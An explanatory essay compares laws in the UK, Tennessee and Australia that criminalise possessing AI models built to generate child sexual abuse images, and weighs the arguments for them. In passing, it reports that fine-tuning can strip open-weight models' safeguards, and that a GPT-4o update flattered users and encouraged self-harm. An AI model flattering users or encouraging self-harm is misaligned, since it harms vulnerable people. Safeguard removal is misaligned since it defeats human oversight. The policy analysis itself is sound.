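# Should Possessing AI Model Weights That Can Produce Illegal Content or Dangerous Help Be a Crime?

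## Model weights and the law of possession

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what an AI model does. Many developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and run on a private computer. People use such models to write, program, translate and draw. Some can also produce content that is illegal to make or have, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM, used here for both real and generated material), or give help with serious crimes, such as those involving weapons or cyberattacks. Prohibited generation means producing either kind of output.

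Tennessee and the United Kingdom have made it a crime to possess a model made for producing abuse images. Some proposals would also cover powerful general-purpose models. Others would not criminalize possession and would punish only people who make, supply or use a model for crime. The dispute depends partly on what a weights file is and partly on much older law about when possession alone is a crime.

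### What weights are and how people run them

A modern AI model passes its input through layers of simple units, each connected to many others. Every connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, a program feeds the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The developer ends up with a file of weights, which are numbers that nobody chose by hand. Someone who opens the file sees only those numbers. A program has to load them and run a request through them to produce an output. An image model typically starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the request is left.

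An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and then run on their own computer, even offline. Nothing the user types goes to the developer. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's computers, so each request goes there, and the company can refuse it, record it or close the user's account. Developers of open-weight models often supply filters that block harmful requests, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the weights can simply switch the filters off.

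Privacy is one of the main lawful reasons for people to run a model on their own hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes among the benefits of open weights keeping sensitive data on the premises and using a model without a reliable connection. A hospital or law firm might want the same setup that would suit an offender.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run language models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The models it examined had between about 4 billion and 33 billion weights. Epoch added that the real lag could be longer, because developers of small open models may tune them to do well on particular tests. It also reported that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models have trailed the best closed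 ones by only about four months on average. But these are mostly not the models that people run at home. The largest take substantial computing power and skill to run or modify, which is why Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A website can take a model down, which deters casual users, but every copy already on a private disk still works.

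### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains an image model further on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Initially training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that because it starts from an already trained model.

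Changing a model costs even less with an adapter, a small add-on file of weights that changes what a larger model produces. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for language models that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of new ones. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million in all. Ordinary fine-tuning could alter every one of them. The adapter consists of two thin tables, one of 4,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,000, which together hold only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the layer. The program multiplies them to produce a full-sized table of corrections and adds it to the original. For the language model GPT-3, the method cut the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

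Adapters for image models are also much smaller than the models themselves. *LoRAShield* (2025), a paper on the safe sharing of adapters, reports that a full image model often takes up more than 5 gigabytes and an adapter about 100 megabytes. A user can load several adapters onto one base model and adjust the strength of each. An adapter produces nothing without the base model, which may be an ordinary one that millions of people have.

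Adapters are now the most popular way to customise image models. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) mentions new subjects and artistic styles as common uses, and adds that the low cost has also made misuse easier. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 publicly available model variants intended to depict identifiable people, downloaded almost 15 million times in total since November 2022. In the part of the sample they examined closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that any of them had agreed. Most of the variants were adapters, which can be made on an ordinary home computer.

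Because altering a model is easy, it matters who altered it and why. A purpose-built model is a model or adapter that someone made or altered in order to produce prohibited output. A general model is one made for broad lawful use that a user can also use to produce prohibited output.

### What a model can do, could do and has done

Three facts about a model on someone's disk are easy to confuse: what it can produce today, what it could produce after a little further training, and what its holder has produced with it.

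A model's present ability is the easiest to establish, since an examiner can run the model and look. Its ability after further training is much harder to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do once a malicious user has fine-tuned it. That is sensible advice for a developer deciding whether to publish, but it is a very broad way to describe what a private person has at home, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. They conclude that technical defences can at most make the work burdensome.

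How burdensome further training is depends on what the model lacks. If the model learned something in training and was later trained to refuse, a little fine-tuning may remove the refusal. If it never learned the subject, the user has to supply the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science from the training data has produced durable safeguards in some experiments, but removing simpler things, such as toxic language, has not. Even removing whole fields is not dependable, since one attempt to filter the data for an OpenAI model failed. "Cheap further training" therefore means something different for a model that needs only slight adjustment to draw an illegal picture than for one that would first have to learn much of virology.

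Running a model does not change its weights, so a file used to produce ten thousand illegal images is identical to a fresh copy. Evidence of use has to come from other sources, such as saved images, a record of requests, or messages to other people.

### How having a thing becomes a crime

A person commits a possession offence by knowingly having something under their control, whether or not they use it. Such offences fit awkwardly with the principle that criminal law punishes people for what they do. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) opens its chapter on liability with that principle. Guilt requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something that the person was able to do, and the explanatory note rules out liability for "mere thoughts". The institute adopted the code in 1962, and it influenced 34 American state codes over the next two decades.

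Possession in itself is neither a bodily movement nor an omission, according to the commentary on Hawaii's statute, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes under *Voluntary act includes possession*. The legislature therefore had to declare it an act. Section 2.01(4) of the Model Penal Code does this in a single sentence, and Illinois has nearly the same words in the section of the Illinois Compiled Statutes headed *Possession as voluntary act*. Possession is an act if the holder "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed", or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it.

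The first half of the rule concerns how a person got the thing. Someone who knowingly downloads an adapter has acted, and their continued possession is the result of that act. The second half covers people who acquire a thing innocently, such as someone who buys a used computer, finds an adapter on the disk a week later, learns what it is and leaves it there. According to the explanatory note, a law against having a thing implies a duty to give it up as soon as one becomes aware of it, so keeping it is a failure to do what the law requires. Giving up a file usually means deleting it.

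Lawyers distinguish actual possession, where the item is on or very near the person, from constructive possession, where it is in a place the person controls, such as a house or a car. A weights file on a home computer is an example of constructive possession. More than one person can possess the same item at once, according to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks. If two people share the computer, the prosecution will have to show which of them knew about the file. Momentary control may not be enough for possession. The New Jersey Courts' model jury charge *Possession* (2018) excludes control that is passing, fleeting or uncertain.

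The offence also requires knowledge, and a person may know that a file is on the disk without knowing what it does. Under the New Jersey charge, the prosecution must prove that the holder knew of the item and knew its character. Under the rule in a Hawaii firearms case from 2000, the defendant had to know of having the object, but recklessness was enough as to the quality that made it illegal, namely that it was a firearm. This difference could decide a case about model weights, because a person who merely sees a file of numbers with an uninformative name in a folder cannot tell what it does.

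The mental element, or *mens rea*, is what the prosecution must prove about the accused person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code grades it, and under the Code people act purposely when the forbidden conduct or result is their conscious aim. They act knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts, and awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough unless they actually believe it does not. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

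Section 2.01(4) does not depend on what the holder plans to do. Critics of possession crimes object to this because a court can convict someone before anybody has chosen to cause harm.

### Which things, and which holders

A legislature that wants a possession offence must still decide what it covers, and older laws on weapons and tools offer several patterns. One is contraband, which is unlawful to possess whatever the holder intends. The Pennsylvania weapons statute quoted in *Commonwealth v. Adams* comes close. It names bombs, grenades and machine guns, and its wording on possession does not mention their intended use, although Pennsylvania law gives a defence to someone who keeps such a weapon solely as a curio.

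The same statute covers a firearm "specially made or specially adapted for concealment or silent discharge". To apply this phrase, a court has to look at how the weapon was made or altered. The phrase covers a gun altered for either purpose but not an ordinary one, although both can kill. The purpose that matters is that of whoever made or adapted the weapon, and the present owner may not share it. A statute can therefore define an object by its purpose and still treat it as contraband, as long as the owner's own plans make no difference.

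The law on burglary tools follows another pattern, making it a crime to possess a tool while planning to use it for a break-in. A crowbar is a dual-use tool, meaning it has substantial lawful uses but can also serve a crime. Having one is lawful for a carpenter but criminal for someone who means to break into a shop with it.

Applying these patterns to AI models gives three legal tests. A capability test covers a model because of what it can produce, and the main evidence comes from running it. A purpose test covers a model because of what it was made or adapted to do, and the main evidence is its training data, the changes made to it, and how its maker described it. An intent test covers a holder because of what that person means to do with the model, and the main evidence is the holder's words and conduct.

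A legislature that adopts a capability test must also decide whether to count only what a model can do now or also what it could do after further training. If the test counts the latter and sets no limit on the effort involved, it could cover almost any capable open-weight model. Under any of the tests, the legislature must still choose the mental element. A statute might use a purpose test to identify the forbidden adapter and require the holder to know what the adapter was for, but not to plan to use it. Legislatures can also combine the tests, for example by punishing possession of a dangerous general model only when the holder intends an attack.

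### Four holders

Four invented people show how these facts can come apart.

The illustrator has a general image model and uses it to draw book covers. Nobody has altered the model to produce abuse images, and she has never made one. She has not tried to find out whether it can produce an illegal picture now, and she does not know how much more training it would need to do so if it can't.

In the hypothetical case of the adapter holder, police find a small file on his laptop that someone trained on the likeness of a named child, but they find no images and no record of any request. Similar models exist. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page with links to models for making abuse images that featured the likeness of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. In the adapter holder's case, however, the likeness alone does not establish the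 maker's purpose, so a prosecutor relying on a purpose test would need further evidence.

The tester has an exact copy of the adapter holder's file. She works on a system for detecting abuse material and keeps the file to check whether the system catches it. A rule based only on the file would have to treat the two people the same way.

The language-model holder has an open-weight model that could help someone carry out a grave attack, but he uses it for programming and has never asked it for such help. Such models exist, at least for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a report from October 2026 in which a model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Like the illustrator, he has a general model and has used it only lawfully. But his model already has the dangerous ability without further training,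 and a single misuse could hurt a great many people.

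## Laws that punish having a model

The illustrator, the adapter holder and the language-model holder would fare much the same under British law as in Tennessee, because both jurisdictions made it a crime to have a model made for producing child abuse images, whatever the owner has done with it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, proposed a similar law in 2025. All three measures apply a purpose test, so none covers a model merely because it can produce an illegal picture. They differ a good deal in detail, including whether possession itself is the crime.

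### The British offence

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to close a gap in the law. Making or possessing an AI-generated abuse image was already a crime, but the fine-tuned models behind such images were not illegal, according to a UK government factsheet. Offenders were training ordinary models further on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the results to one another. If police found such a model but no images, they could not charge the owner with possessing it.

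In the UK, section 46A makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating images of child sexual abuse (CSA) or in "facilitating" their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The Act calls such a thing a CSA image-generator.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A weights file is information in electronic form, so a court need not decide whether it is also a program. The mention of services matters for people who sell access to a model on their own server without ever handing over the file. (It is harder to see how anyone could possess a service, but a person can certainly supply one.)

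The phrase "made or adapted for use" refers to what someone did to the object, regardless of the present owner's plans. As under the Pennsylvania rule on specially adapted guns, the altered object is contraband no matter who has it. The word "adapted" matters because many offenders alter ordinary models instead of building their own. It is debatable how far the phrase extends, for instance whether it covers a model tuned for lawful pornography.

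"Facilitating" extends the offence to things that only contribute to an image, such as an adapter, which needs a base model. The adapter's holder could not avoid liability by arguing that the base model contributed most to the image. The base model itself stays lawful if nobody made or altered it for abuse images, even though it supplies nearly all the weights.

The Act takes its definition of the images from older law. The definition includes indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The government expects most AI-generated images to count as pseudo-photographs. The definition also includes "prohibited images" of children under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a category meant for images such as drawings and cartoons. A model made to draw abuse in a cartoon style can therefore fall within the definition,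 as can one made to produce photorealistic images. Models made to write stories about abuse or to design weapons fall outside it, because it covers only images.

The section does not require the prosecution to prove that the holder knew what the thing was, but holders have a defence if they can prove that they did not know and had no cause to suspect.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A magistrates' court, which handles less serious cases, can impose a shorter term or a fine. The maximum is the same whether someone trained the model, sold it or merely kept it, so the judge has to distinguish between them. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months in prison comes under the 2003 Act's notification rules for sex offenders. A trafficking victim who was compelled to commit the offence cannot use the special defence that the Modern Slavery Act 2015 provides for many other crimes.

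The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and by companies and associations formed under UK law. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, that person is also guilty.

Suppose a firm runs a website where users share adapters. The Act protects a host that did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file on finding out. If the firm learns that one of the files is a CSA image-generator and leaves it up, it loses that protection, and a director who agreed to leave it up could go to prison. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) explains that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act also makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

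Since 2015 British law has punished people for possessing any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The Act extends that offence to guidance about AI-generated abuse images. A person could therefore commit one crime by keeping a purpose-built model and another by keeping the instructions for using it. By contrast, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which gives police guidance on tools that fake intimate images, concerns offences of making and supplying them.

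Section 72 did not take effect when the Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, and nobody can commit the new offence until it does. It is not among the sections that the Act started automatically, either at once or after two months, so it starts only when the Secretary of State makes regulations for it. The UK government's first commencement regulations brought only certain provisions into force on 29 June 2026, the date Tang gives for the Act taking effect. In late August the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. By November the government had made further regulations under the Act, including one that starts section 242, so the position of section 72 may have changed.

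The section covers England and Wales. According to the factsheet, the offence will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

### Tennessee's three felonies

Tennessee's law became Public Chapter 257 on 29 April 2025, a year before the British Act received royal assent, and has been in force since 1 July 2025. The state's House of Representatives voted 94 to 0 in favour, according to FastDemocracy (2025), a service that tracks legislation.

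As filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 769* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess "technology, software, or digital tools" that someone designed to create sexual material showing a minor. The sexual activity can be real, or simulated if it is patently offensive. Two drafts of the companion bill, *Senate Bill 741*, have the same operative wording. The Tennessee Courts' *Juvenile Legislative Update 2025* (2025) describes the enacted offence in matching terms.

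The bill does not define "technology", "software" or "digital tools". A complete image model would probably count as any of these. A defence lawyer might argue that an adapter is only part of a tool. The British definition leaves little room for that argument because it covers information and includes things that help create an image.

The bill also lacks the word "adapted". Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model on abuse images has arguably designed a new tool, but the defence could reply that the real designer was the company that first trained the model, which had other purposes. A court may well find this unpersuasive, since the fine-tuned file would not exist without the later work, but the British wording avoids the argument by including "adapted".

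The prosecution must prove that the accused acted knowingly, but the wording leaves room for dispute about whether they must have known what the tool was designed for or only that they had it.

Unlike the British offence, Tennessee's has three grades. Possessing such a tool is a Class E felony, which carries one to six years in prison according to LegiList's *SB 741* (2025). Distributing one is a more serious Class C felony, and producing one is a Class B felony, the most serious of the three.

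Most of the bill's second half is about evidence. In deciding what a tool was designed for, a court must consider any logically relevant factor, including these seven:

- what the defendant has said about its use;
- whether the defendant possesses sexual material involving a minor of the kind the law describes;
- any spoken or written instructions that came with it;
- any accompanying material that explains or shows its use;
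- how the supplier advertised or offered it when the defendant obtained it;
- whether it has legitimate uses in the community, and how extensive they are;
- expert testimony about its use.

Instructions, descriptions and advertising are good evidence of what a maker or seller intended. The defendant's own statements and image collection are weaker evidence, since the defendant may have had no contact with the maker. A man who boasts online about what he will do with an ordinary image model reveals his own plans, but the company that trained the model designed it for something else. A Tennessee court would still have to consider the boast when deciding what the tool was designed for.

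The Tennessee courts' summary blurs this distinction further by describing the factors as a way to determine whether people used or possessed tools "with intent to create" the material. That would be an intent test, whereas the bill's text sets out a purpose test. The statute's wording governs, but the mixture of factors gives a prosecutor some room to offer proof of a bad intention instead of proof about the tool.

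Counting the defendant's images as evidence is also odd, because police who find abuse images can already charge the person with possessing them. The new offence adds most when police find a tool but no images, and then the lack of images helps the defence.

### The Australian proposal

Chaney's bill would make it an offence to obtain a model, but not simply to possess one. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (2025) covers anyone who downloads or accesses a technology, supplies it, offers to supply it, or enables another person to access it. The technology's "sole or dominant purpose" must be to create child abuse material, and the person must have used a carriage service, the Australian legal term for a telecommunications service, which includes an internet connection. The maximum penalty for each of these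 acts is 15 years in prison.

The bill's carriage service requirement leaves a gap. Someone who downloads a purpose-built model commits the offence at that moment, but someone who gets the same file from a friend on a memory stick and runs it on an offline computer appears to commit no offence under the bill by having it. Under the British and Tennessee laws, how the file arrived makes no difference. However, a download often leaves a dated record, which may be easier to prove than what a person knew about a file on an old disk.

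The Australian phrase "sole or dominant purpose" is also the narrowest of the three descriptions. The British wording does not require abuse images to be the main use. If someone adapted a model partly for abuse images but mainly for lawful pornography, a British prosecutor could at least argue that it was adapted for the forbidden use. An Australian prosecutor would have to prove that abuse images were the dominant purpose.

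The bill goes further than the British and Tennessee laws in another respect. It would create a second offence, also with a 15-year maximum, for gathering or sharing data over a carriage service in order to train or create such a technology. This offence depends on intent and can be committed before any model exists. A person who gathered photographs of a child from social media for that purpose could be guilty without ever training an adapter, but someone who gathered them for a family album would not be. The bill has defences for law enforcement and for research that a minister has approved in writing.

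The bill's supporting papers are less careful than its text. The Parliament of Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum and Statement of Compatibility with Human Rights* (2025), circulated by Chaney, acknowledges that the measure interferes with privacy, including what people keep in the family home. It calls the interference proportionate because abuse material may victimise a real child and makes abuse seem normal. But it defends an offence of "generating" abuse material, which the bill does not contain. It also relies on the rule that courts consider whether a reasonable person would find a depiction offensive. These are reasons for banning images, but the memorandum does not explain why downloading a tool and never using it is harmful or dangerous enough to punish.

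Chaney introduced the bill in 2025. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), an international database of AI policies, still listed it as proposed when an analyst updated the entry on 28 April 2026.

### Comparing the three

| | UK, section 46A | Tennessee, Public Chapter 257 | Australia, Chaney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted April 2026; not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 1 July 2025 | Proposed in July 2025; still listed as a proposal in April 2026 |
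| Is possession enough? | Yes | Yes, if knowing | No; the person must download, access or supply it using a carriage service |
| What it covers | A program, electronic information or service | Technology, software or digital tools | A technology, including AI |
| Required purpose | Made or adapted for creating abuse images or facilitating their creation | Designed for the purpose of creating sexual material involving a minor | Sole or dominant purpose of creating child abuse material |
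| Penalty for a holder | Up to 5 years | 1 to 6 years | Up to 15 years for downloading or accessing |
| Penalty for a maker | Up to 5 years | A higher grade of felony | Up to 15 years for gathering the data with intent |

The prison terms are maximums, so they are a poor guide to the sentence a judge would give a first offender who kept one file. Still, the proposed Australian maximum for downloading a model is three times the British maximum for possessing one, and the Australian maximum would be the same for someone who sold the model to hundreds of others.

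### What would happen to the three holders

The illustrator commits no offence under any of these laws. Her image model has many lawful uses, and nobody altered it to draw abuse. If she later reads that a certain wording can make the model produce an illegal picture, keeping it is still lawful, because all three laws depend on the model's purpose rather than what it can produce.

Even if she decided to make such a picture, her unmodified model would not become a CSA image-generator under British law. In Tennessee, anything she said about the plan would be evidence of what the model was designed for, though the model's wide legitimate use should count heavily in her favor. If she fine-tuned the model to produce abuse images, she would have adapted it for the forbidden use under British law, and she would probably have produced a prohibited tool under Tennessee law.

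The adapter holder's case is much closer. Once section 46A is in force, his file will plainly be a "thing" under it, and it will not matter that he has no images or record of use. The prosecution's difficulty will be proving the maker's purpose, because an adapter that reproduces a child's face could also be used to put that child in a birthday card. The purpose would be fairly clear if the adapter was trained on abuse images, or if the page he downloaded it from advertised it for making them. He could then face up to five years in prison, although he had never run it.

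A Tennessee court would look for the same evidence. The statute would require it to consider the advertising and any instructions, as well as the fact that he has no abuse images, which favours him. The prosecution would need to prove that he knowingly possessed the tool. If he had trained the adapter himself, he would face the much more serious charge of production.

Under the Chaney bill, his liability would depend first on how he got the file. If he downloaded it and its dominant purpose was to create abuse material, he would face up to 15 years. If he trained it at home, the downloading offence would not apply, but he might have committed the data offence when he collected the child's photographs online. If someone handed him the finished file on a disk, neither offence would seem to apply.

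None of the three laws covers the language-model holder. They apply to sexual material involving children, and his model is dangerous because it can help with a grave attack. They would not cover him even if someone had fine-tuned the model specially for attacks, though other laws on computer crime or terrorism might then apply. To punish him for possession, a legislature would have to extend the law to models that can help with such attacks. It would also have to drop the purpose test, because his model is a general one.

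## The case for punishing possession of purpose-built models

People who defend these laws argue that nobody should be free to keep a model made to produce abuse images. They can argue this without showing that the illustrator or the language-model holder deserves punishment. The UK government, Kate Chaney and the Australian Federal Police Association, which represents officers and is separate from the force, all take this view. So does the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation legally permitted to view abuse material, which it works to remove from the internet. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the foundation also supports the European Parliament's position in negotiations over a new EU directive. The proposal would make it a crime to possess a model designed to produce CSAM.

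### Images that a holder can make again

Someone who wanted to keep viewing abuse images once had to store them or find them again, and both could leave evidence. A purpose-built model removes the need for a collection. In an interview quoted in Cyber Daily's *International Justice Mission Australia CEO responds to MP’s bill* (2025), Chaney complained that offenders can "delete the images, and then recreate them whenever they want". If police search the computer after the images are deleted, they find only the model. The British offence is meant to close this gap.

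A model built to depict a particular child will usually give its holder new pictures instead of recreating the old ones, because each picture starts from random noise. Unlike a collection of images, which is finite, the model can go on producing pictures of that child for as long as someone has a copy. The Internet Watch Foundation describes such models as turning one instance of abuse into "a renewable, tradeable commodity".

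This is a good reason to worry about purpose-built models, but the illustrator may also be able to use her general model to make an illegal picture, delete it and make another. If the ease of remaking images were enough to justify a possession offence, it would justify one for every capable image model. Supporters who don't want to go that far need another reason to single out purpose-built models.

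### The child whose likeness a model reproduces

One reason to punish possession is that many of these models reproduce the likeness of a real child. The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted. Images of the abuse spread widely online. She is now in her 20s, and offenders have used those images to train adapters, which they have offered as free downloads.

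The likeness argument is that such an adapter wrongs Olivia for as long as anyone keeps it, even if they never run it. The argument builds on a common reason for punishing possession of abuse photographs: keeping a record of a child's abuse wrongs the child again. The adapter was made from the record of Olivia's abuse and, unlike a photograph, also lets its holder depict things that never happened to her.

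Survivors' accounts support part of this. Megan, a survivor whom *The Guardian* interviewed in 2024, feared that altered images could make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nearly 70% lived in constant fear that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma.

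The survey predates today's image generators and concerns images in circulation. Its findings make it very likely that survivors suffer from knowing that people trade models of them, but they do not show that an unused file harms a woman who never learns of it. Supporters can reply that an act can wrong someone who never finds out about it, as when a man secretly films his neighbour. That seems right for an adapter trained on images of a child's abuse, but it is less clear for one trained on ordinary photographs, where the wrong may depend on what the maker wanted it for.

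Not all purpose-built models reproduce a particular child. In December 2025 IWF analysts counted 202 models available in one offenders' forum. Some reproduced identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars, but others were designed to generate particular kinds of sexual content. Makers may have trained these on real victims' images too, though nobody could recognise the victims in the results.

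For models that depict nobody in particular, the IWF relies more on the images' effect on viewers. It argues that realistic synthetic material reinforces sexual interest in children and may lead some viewers to seek contact with a child. Its evidence includes a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking direct contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it after viewing. Without a comparison group, these answers cannot establish that the viewing caused the contact, and the survey covered abuse material in general, not synthetic material specifically. The IWF also reports that there is no evidence that AI images work as a safe substitute.

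### Nothing lawful to lose

Most possession offences burden some innocent people. A ban on crowbars, for example, would stop some burglaries but deprive many carpenters of a useful tool. Supporters say that a ban on purpose-built models would burden almost no innocent people. The Australian Federal Police Association's *AFPA Supports Bill to Criminalise AI Child Abuse Tools* (2025) cites two child safety specialists, the former detective inspector Jon Rouse and Colm Gannon of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, who say these tools have no public benefit. Gannon is not wholly independent, since Chaney, in *Criminal Code Amendment Bill*, credits the centre's Australian branch with working closely on the measure. But it is hard to think of a good reason for a private person to want such a model.

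This argument gives supporters a reason to limit the offence to purpose-built models, because a ban would deprive the illustrator of a tool she uses for book covers, whereas the adapter holder would lose nothing he had a right to. The UK government draws the line in the same place. It says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for making abuse material and will not criminalise AI developers.

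The tester, however, has a lawful use for the file. The British approach lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess these models for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing future crime by finding out what the models can do. So the claim has to be that such models have no lawful use outside a small group of organisations that the government can authorise.

The argument also works only if courts can tell which models are purpose-built. Chaney describes tools designed for the "sole purpose" of creating abuse material, and banning those prevents no lawful use. Her description fits her own bill fairly well but the broader British offence less well.

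### Acting before police find an image

A sceptic might say that the existing British offences on AI-generated abuse images are enough because using a purpose-built model to make such images is already an offence, and someone who has a model but has never used it has produced nothing illegal.

The sceptic is right about guilt but ignores how hard it can be to prove. Running a model leaves no trace in the weights, so if a holder thoroughly deletes the pictures he made, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that he ever made any. English attempt law is unlikely to help, because it requires an act that is more than merely preparatory to the crime, and keeping a file will rarely meet that test. A possession offence lets police act even when the model is the only evidence they find.

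Generated images also weaken one of the quicker ways of finding offenders. British border officers can scan a phone or laptop in about 15 seconds for images in a national database of known abuse material. The UK government acknowledges that the scan finds only what is already in the database, so it would miss newly generated images. It would also miss the model unless officials added such files to the database. But where possessing the model is a crime, an officer who found it in a fuller search would at least have grounds for a charge.

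Alex Caruana, the Australian police association's president, argues that every hour police spend on AI-generated material is an hour they cannot spend finding a real child in danger. The images are now so realistic that IWF analysts can often tell one is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. An investigator without that knowledge might search for a child who does not exist. If police can seize the model, they do not have to wait for its images to appear and then investigate each one. The association does not estimate the hours involved, and it describes Chaney's bill as a ban on possession, which overstates what the bill would do.

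The British offence of possessing a manual on sexually abusing children is a precedent for punishing possession of purpose-built models. If a person can go to prison for keeping instructions, it would be odd to let them keep a working model built to generate child sexual abuse material.

These replies answer the sceptic in cases where someone has a model but police can find no images. Nobody seems to know how common such cases are. Chaney, the police association and the British factsheet all describe the gap, but none gives the number of investigations that have failed because of it.

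Elsewhere the gap may be in the image laws themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that AI-generated abuse images are not illegal in every EU country. Those countries could start by banning the images. The United States has a harder problem, because a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, although it does not protect their production. If the government cannot punish private possession of these images, it may struggle to justify punishing possession of a model built to make them.

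### What the IWF's figures count

The best-known evidence for these laws comes from the IWF. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The British government repeats this as an increase of 26,385%, a percentage that is so large mainly because the earlier number was so small. Still images have increased too. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. If the second half of the year matches the first, the total for 2026 will be about 2.8 times that for 2025. (The foundation's annual report gave a slightly higher figure for 2025, 4,586, which hardly changes the trend.)

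In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated imagery, with 8,029 images and videos in total. The foundation says the number of videos depends partly on what the public reports and where its own analysts search. It adds that the release of several open-source video models that year may have contributed to the rise in videos.

The count may also be too low. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests this, so some convincing fakes are probably recorded as photographs. Even so, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the AI share at just 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. It also warns that the same child may appear many times, so the image count doesn't show how many victims there are.

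These figures are good evidence that people are making and sharing much more of this material, but they do not show how many people hold purpose-built models, because one person can make thousands of images with a model and another may keep a model for years without sharing anything. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) mentions a few well-known creators who produce the longer and more sophisticated material. Some of the images may come from general models or commercial apps, which a ban on purpose-built models would not cover.

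The web page with links to models of 128 named victims and the forum with 202 models are more direct evidence, and they show that the adapter holder is a realistic example. But these are counts of victims and available models, so we don't know from them how many people downloaded anything. Some discussions where offenders share models have had tens of thousands of views, but one person can view a discussion many times without downloading a file.

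The Internet Watch Foundation believes there are many more such models than it can see, because people keep them offline and exchange them over encrypted networks. This is plausible, but for the same reason nobody has a reliable count.

### Yaffe's defence of possession crimes

Critics who say that possession offences punish a condition rather than an act often compare them to vagrancy laws, as Dubber does in *Policing Possession* (2001). American courts do not accept vagrancy, meaning simply being homeless and jobless, as a crime. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe defends possession offences in *In Defense of Criminal Possession* (2016).

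Yaffe agrees with the critics that possession is a status, and that many of the natural arguments for possession crimes fail. He also keeps the rule that criminal liability must include an act or an omission. But he thinks the critics take too narrow a view of omissions. He argues that possessing a thing partly consists in omitting to get rid of it, so a court that convicts someone of possession punishes both a status and an omission, and the omission satisfies the rule. Vagrancy does not satisfy it, so Yaffe can defend possession crimes without defending vagrancy laws. On his account, someone who has a thing only in the course of getting rid of it is not omitting to do so, and should not be guilty.

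The argument fits weights rather well because an adapter holder can delete his file in seconds, whereas a gun owner who wants to disarm has to find someone who can lawfully take the gun. Once the adapter holder knows what the file is, failing to delete it is a very clear omission. Backups weaken the argument a little, since a person may delete the copy he remembers and leave another on an old phone. The argument is also weaker if the holder never learned what the file was.

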